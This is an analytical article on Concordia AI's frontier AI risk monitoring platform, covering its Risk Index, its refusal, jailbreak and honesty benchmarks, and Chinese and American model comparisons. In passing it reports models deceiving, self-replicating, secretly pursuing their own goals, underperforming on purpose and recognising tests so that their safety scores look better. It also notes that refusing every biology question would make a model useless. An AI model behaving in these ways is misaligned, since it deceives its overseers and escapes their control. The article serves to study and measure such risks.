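The coding test is an exception, since almost anyone would count cyberattacks as a frontier risk. Many of the university and laboratory studies in the newsletter are also exceptions, which suggests that CAICT's description fits official testing better than Chinese research as a whole. But even in its November report, CAICT did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear risks, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president had spoken publicly about their importance.

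## How did the monitoring platform measure risk, and what did it find?

CAICT's coding tests and PACEbench each cover one group of models at one time, while Concordia AI's monitoring platform repeats its tests to track changes over time. Before launching the platform, Concordia AI had worked with Shanghai AI Lab on the question of how dangerous a model can be before its developer should hold it back.

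### Red lines, yellow lines and zones

In 2025 the two organisations published the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to identifying, measuring and reducing severe risks. Its red lines are outcomes that no developer should allow, and its yellow lines are early warnings based on concrete scenarios that could lead to those outcomes. Each scenario combines the setting in which a model works, the source of the threat, and the ability that makes the harm possible. For example, if the red line is a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid, the scenario might involve a model with open internet access, a criminal group giving it orders, and an ability to find and exploit software flaws without help. The same ability would be less dangerous in a model with no network connection.

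The lines divide models into three zones. Developers can release a green-zone model as usual if they keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Developers should suspend work on a red-zone model or withhold it until the risk is low enough.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Shanghai AI Lab applied these zones to 18 models, including eight from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Concordia AI's staff contributed to the work, according to The Cognitive Revolution. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research, in which a model secretly pursues a goal of its own during development. Most models were green for self-replication and deception, but several reasoning models were yellow. Most models were yellow for persuasion because they could change people's opinions effectively.

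The lab couldn't rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry, and said it would need detailed threat modelling to reach a firm result. The zones are broad, so a model can become much more dangerous without leaving the green one. The researchers saw signs of this in cyber offence, where newer models had gradually lower safety scores, though all were still green.

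### How the platform scores a model

The monitoring platform uses scores instead of zones, so it shows gradual changes. Its four domains leave out persuasion, where the lab had most clearly found models in the yellow zone.

Concordia AI runs two kinds of benchmark on models from the 15 developers. Capability benchmarks measure what a model can do. In CyBench, for example, a model must break into practice systems and find a hidden piece of text. Safety benchmarks measure how a model behaves when someone asks for help with something harmful or pressures it to lie. Each model gets a Capability Score and a Safety Score in each domain, and the Risk Index combines the two.

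Concordia AI announced its first results without the formula for the index. An invented formula can show how such an index behaves: subtract the Safety Score from 100, multiply the answer by the Capability Score, and divide by 100. Here are three invented models:

| Model | Capability Score | Safety Score | Invented index | On the Risk Pareto Frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 24 | Yes |
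| B | 60 | 40 | 36 | Yes |
| C | 50 | 60 | 20 | No |

The Risk Pareto Frontier is the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Among models A, B and C, C is off the frontier because B is both more capable and less safe. A and B are on it because none of the three is more capable than A or less safe than B.

The most capable model is always on the frontier, however safe it is, because no other model can beat it on capability. A place on the frontier therefore doesn't mean that a model is dangerous. If A's Safety Score rose to 99, A would still be on the frontier, though its index in this invented example would fall below 1.

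### Record highs in 2025

In its first edition, for the third quarter of 2025, Concordia AI reported that the highest Risk Index so far had risen over the past year in every domain: by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biological risks, 17% in chemical risks and 50% in loss of control.

These figures describe the riskiest model to date, so they can never fall. If the record is 36 and the next ten models all score 10, it stays at 36 even though the typical new model is much safer. The percentages also don't show which domain is the most dangerous, because a 50% rise from 10 ends at 15, while a 17% rise from 60 ends at about 70.

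The results for individual model families are more varied. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude had consistently low risk in all four domains. Three Chinese families, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen, became riskier and then less risky in cyber offence, biology and chemistry, an improvement that the records alone don't show. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply for Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and biological risk rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan.

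For misuse, the record is still worth watching, because an attacker can choose the riskiest model available. If that model is open-weight, it remains available after its developer releases a safer one. The record is less useful for loss of control, where the danger comes from the model itself. A badly behaved model that few people use may matter less than a slightly unreliable one that runs in thousands of companies.

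Concordia AI also found that reasoning models had far higher Capability Scores than other models but roughly the same Safety Scores. This falls short of the "AI-45° Law", a principle that guided Shanghai AI Lab's tests, which holds that safety should improve in step with capability, like a 45-degree line on a graph. Most models on the Risk Pareto Frontier were reasoning models, but this is weak evidence that they are safer, since high capability also helps put a model there.

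By contrast, the study of image-reading models in issue 20 of the newsletter found that learning to reason made a model's safeguards easier to break. Both results can be right, because that study compared each reasoning model with the model it was built from, while Concordia AI compared two whole groups. Reasoning models are mostly newer, and better safety training may have offset some of the weakening of their safeguards.

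### Open-weight and proprietary models

The most capable models were mostly proprietary, meaning their developers do not release the trained parameters. Overall, Concordia AI found that open-weight and proprietary models had similar levels of capability and safety, except in biological risks, where open-weight models scored notably lower.

Models with similar scores can pose different risks, as Concordia AI explained in a later guide for developers of open-weight models. It published the guide with Z.ai in November 2026 as a companion to the second version of the framework. In the guide, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that one user who removes a model's safeguards can share the altered version with many others. Even harmless retraining can accidentally weaken safeguards. The developer can't see who is misusing the model or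 make anyone install a corrected version.

A Safety Score therefore describes an open-weight model at release and may not stay accurate for long. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers set stricter limits on dangerous capabilities before releasing such models. They also caution against exaggerating the danger, because the largest open-weight models need so much computing power and expertise that mainly well-resourced groups can misuse them. They leave loss of control out of the guide because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The platform's comparison is therefore probably fairer for loss of control than for the three misuse domains.

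### Refusals, jailbreaks and honesty

The safety benchmarks gave some of the most worrying results of the first edition:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval | Refusing harmful biology requests | 40% of models refused over 80% | 35% refused under 50% |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology requests | 15% of models refused over 80% | 35% refused under 20% |
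| SOSBench-Chem | Refusing harmful chemistry requests | 30% of models refused over 80% | 25% refused under 40% |
| StrongReject | Resisting 31 kinds of jailbreak | 40% of models scored over 80 | 20% scored under 60 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored over 80 | 30% scored under 50 |

Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 on StrongReject, which tests resistance to jailbreaks, or prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. Refusal rates in chemistry had hardly improved in a year.

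The cut-offs for the worse results differ from test to test, so that column can't be used to rank the tests. The two biology benchmarks do share a cut-off for good results, and more than twice as many models passed it on SciKnowEval as on SOSBench-Bio. A model's Safety Score in biology must therefore depend a good deal on which questions Concordia AI includes and how much weight it gives them. Refusal rates on harmful requests also don't measure whether a model answers harmless questions, so a model that refused every question about biology would get a perfect score and be useless to a vaccine researcher.

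### Do the scores track real-world harm?

Top scores on the cyber benchmarks rose quickly in a year, but by different amounts. The best score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 on WMDP-Cyber, which tests knowledge about cyberattacks, and from 55.4 to 91.7 on a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities. It rose only from 25.0 to 40.0 on CyBench, where a model has to carry out a break-in. PACEbench, which includes working defences, was harder still. A model can evidently know a lot about attacks and still fail at most of them, so an index that relies more on knowledge tests than on practical tasks will make models look more dangerous.

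In biology, the best models had caught up with human experts on some tasks. Four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, did better than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and two did better at planning cloning experiments. GPT-5 scored 71.5 on questions about DNA and protein sequences, below the experts' 79.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached similar conclusions with its own tests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models outperformed experts with doctorates at writing laboratory procedures and solving laboratory problems. In 2025 they also began to complete cyber tasks that usually require a person with more than ten years of experience. Because both organisations found similar growth, Concordia AI's choice of benchmarks is unlikely to explain it.

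The effect of this growth on danger outside the tests is harder to judge. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review, found substantial uncertainty about the effect on real-world risk, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Testing specialists also haven't settled how benchmark scores relate to real-world capabilities in general. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) lists understanding this better among the American testing organisation's aims.

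Safety Scores may also be too high, because some models notice a test, as Fan and colleagues found.

I would trust the Risk Index to show that one model deserves more scrutiny than another, or that a model family is getting worse. It doesn't measure how likely an attack is, so an index of 40 doesn't mean a model is twice as likely to cause a disaster as one with an index of 20.

### Is honesty a fair proxy for loss of control?

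Concordia AI treats MASK as an early warning of loss of control because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities, actions or intentions. This reasoning has some merit because people who supervise an AI system rely partly on its answers and can't correct a problem that those answers hide.

But a model can be honest and still escape control. The agents that copied themselves in Shanghai AI Lab's experiments didn't need to lie. A model can also be dishonest for ordinary reasons, such as a company telling it to praise a bad product. That is a fault, but it is more a sign that the model follows the company's instructions than that it is trying to avoid supervision.

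Honesty tests also miss a slower kind of failure. On its website for AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Shanghai AI Lab distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which human oversight gradually shrinks. A bank that stops checking its AI system's decisions because they are nearly always right is losing control passively, even if the system is honest.

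The lab's technical report seems to offer a better way to measure risk in this domain, because its researchers tested dishonesty, deliberate underperformance, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research separately. Scoring well on MASK is only weak evidence that people could stop a model, although a low score is a good reason to distrust it.

### Had Chinese models become as risky as American ones?

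Concordia AI noted in its newsletter that People's Daily, the South China Morning Post and a Xinhua newspaper, among others, covered the platform. The first edition supports a narrower conclusion than that Chinese models have reached American levels of risk, though its results could easily be read that way.

The differences between model families don't match their countries of origin. Grok, an American family, had the sharp rise in loss-of-control risk, while three Chinese families became less risky in the other domains after an early peak. The two families with consistently low risk were both American, so Chinese models could be as risky as Grok and still much riskier than Claude.

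Models with the same risk index could also differ in ability. Under the invented formula, a model that scores 80 for capability and 70 for safety has an index of 24, and so does a model that scores 40 for both. The weaker model has the same index as the stronger one only because its safety score is lower.

An American government evaluation suggests that DeepSeek was in roughly that position. In the National Institute of Standards and Technology's announcement of the results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American AI dominated, with "DeepSeek trailing far behind". Lutnick is a politician, and the evaluators had a national interest in the outcome. They also found security shortcomings in DeepSeek's models, and a model with less ability and weaker safeguards can easily have the same Risk Index as a better one.

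The gap in ability has since narrowed. AISI estimated in 2026 that leading Chinese open-weight models were about four to seven months behind closed frontier models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Innovations Like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max Reshape the Global*. If safeguards don't improve as quickly, Chinese models could become riskier than American ones even while they are less capable.

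### The 2026 results

In May 2026, AI Safety in China announced Concordia AI's finding that, by the first quarter of that year, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety in loss of control had stagnated. The improvement was a shift from 2025, when refusals in chemistry had barely changed. Developers probably find it easier to train a model to refuse a recognisable request for a weapon than to be honest in every situation.

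The severalfold rise in risk scores that Concordia AI announced in August 2026 came from version 2.0 of the platform, launched at WAIC on 19 July. This rise isn't directly comparable with the 2025 figures. The largest increase in the first edition was 50% over a year. Two of the three cyber benchmarks it highlighted already had top scores of about 90, which left little room for higher scores, and safeguards against misuse had improved in the meantime. New tests, a new formula or both probably account for part of the jump. The key threshold that multiple models crossed also seems to be new, since Concordia AI didn't mention one among the main findings of the first edition. For a fair comparison, Concordia AI would need to rescore the 2025 models using the version 2.0 method.

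But part of the rise is almost certainly real. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing. Gains like these can raise a risk index even if no safeguard gets weaker. Under the invented formula, a model's index rises from 8 to 18 if its capability rises from 40 to 90 and its safety stays at 80.

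AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to use the best closed systems to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. By the 2026 estimate, they would have four to seven months.
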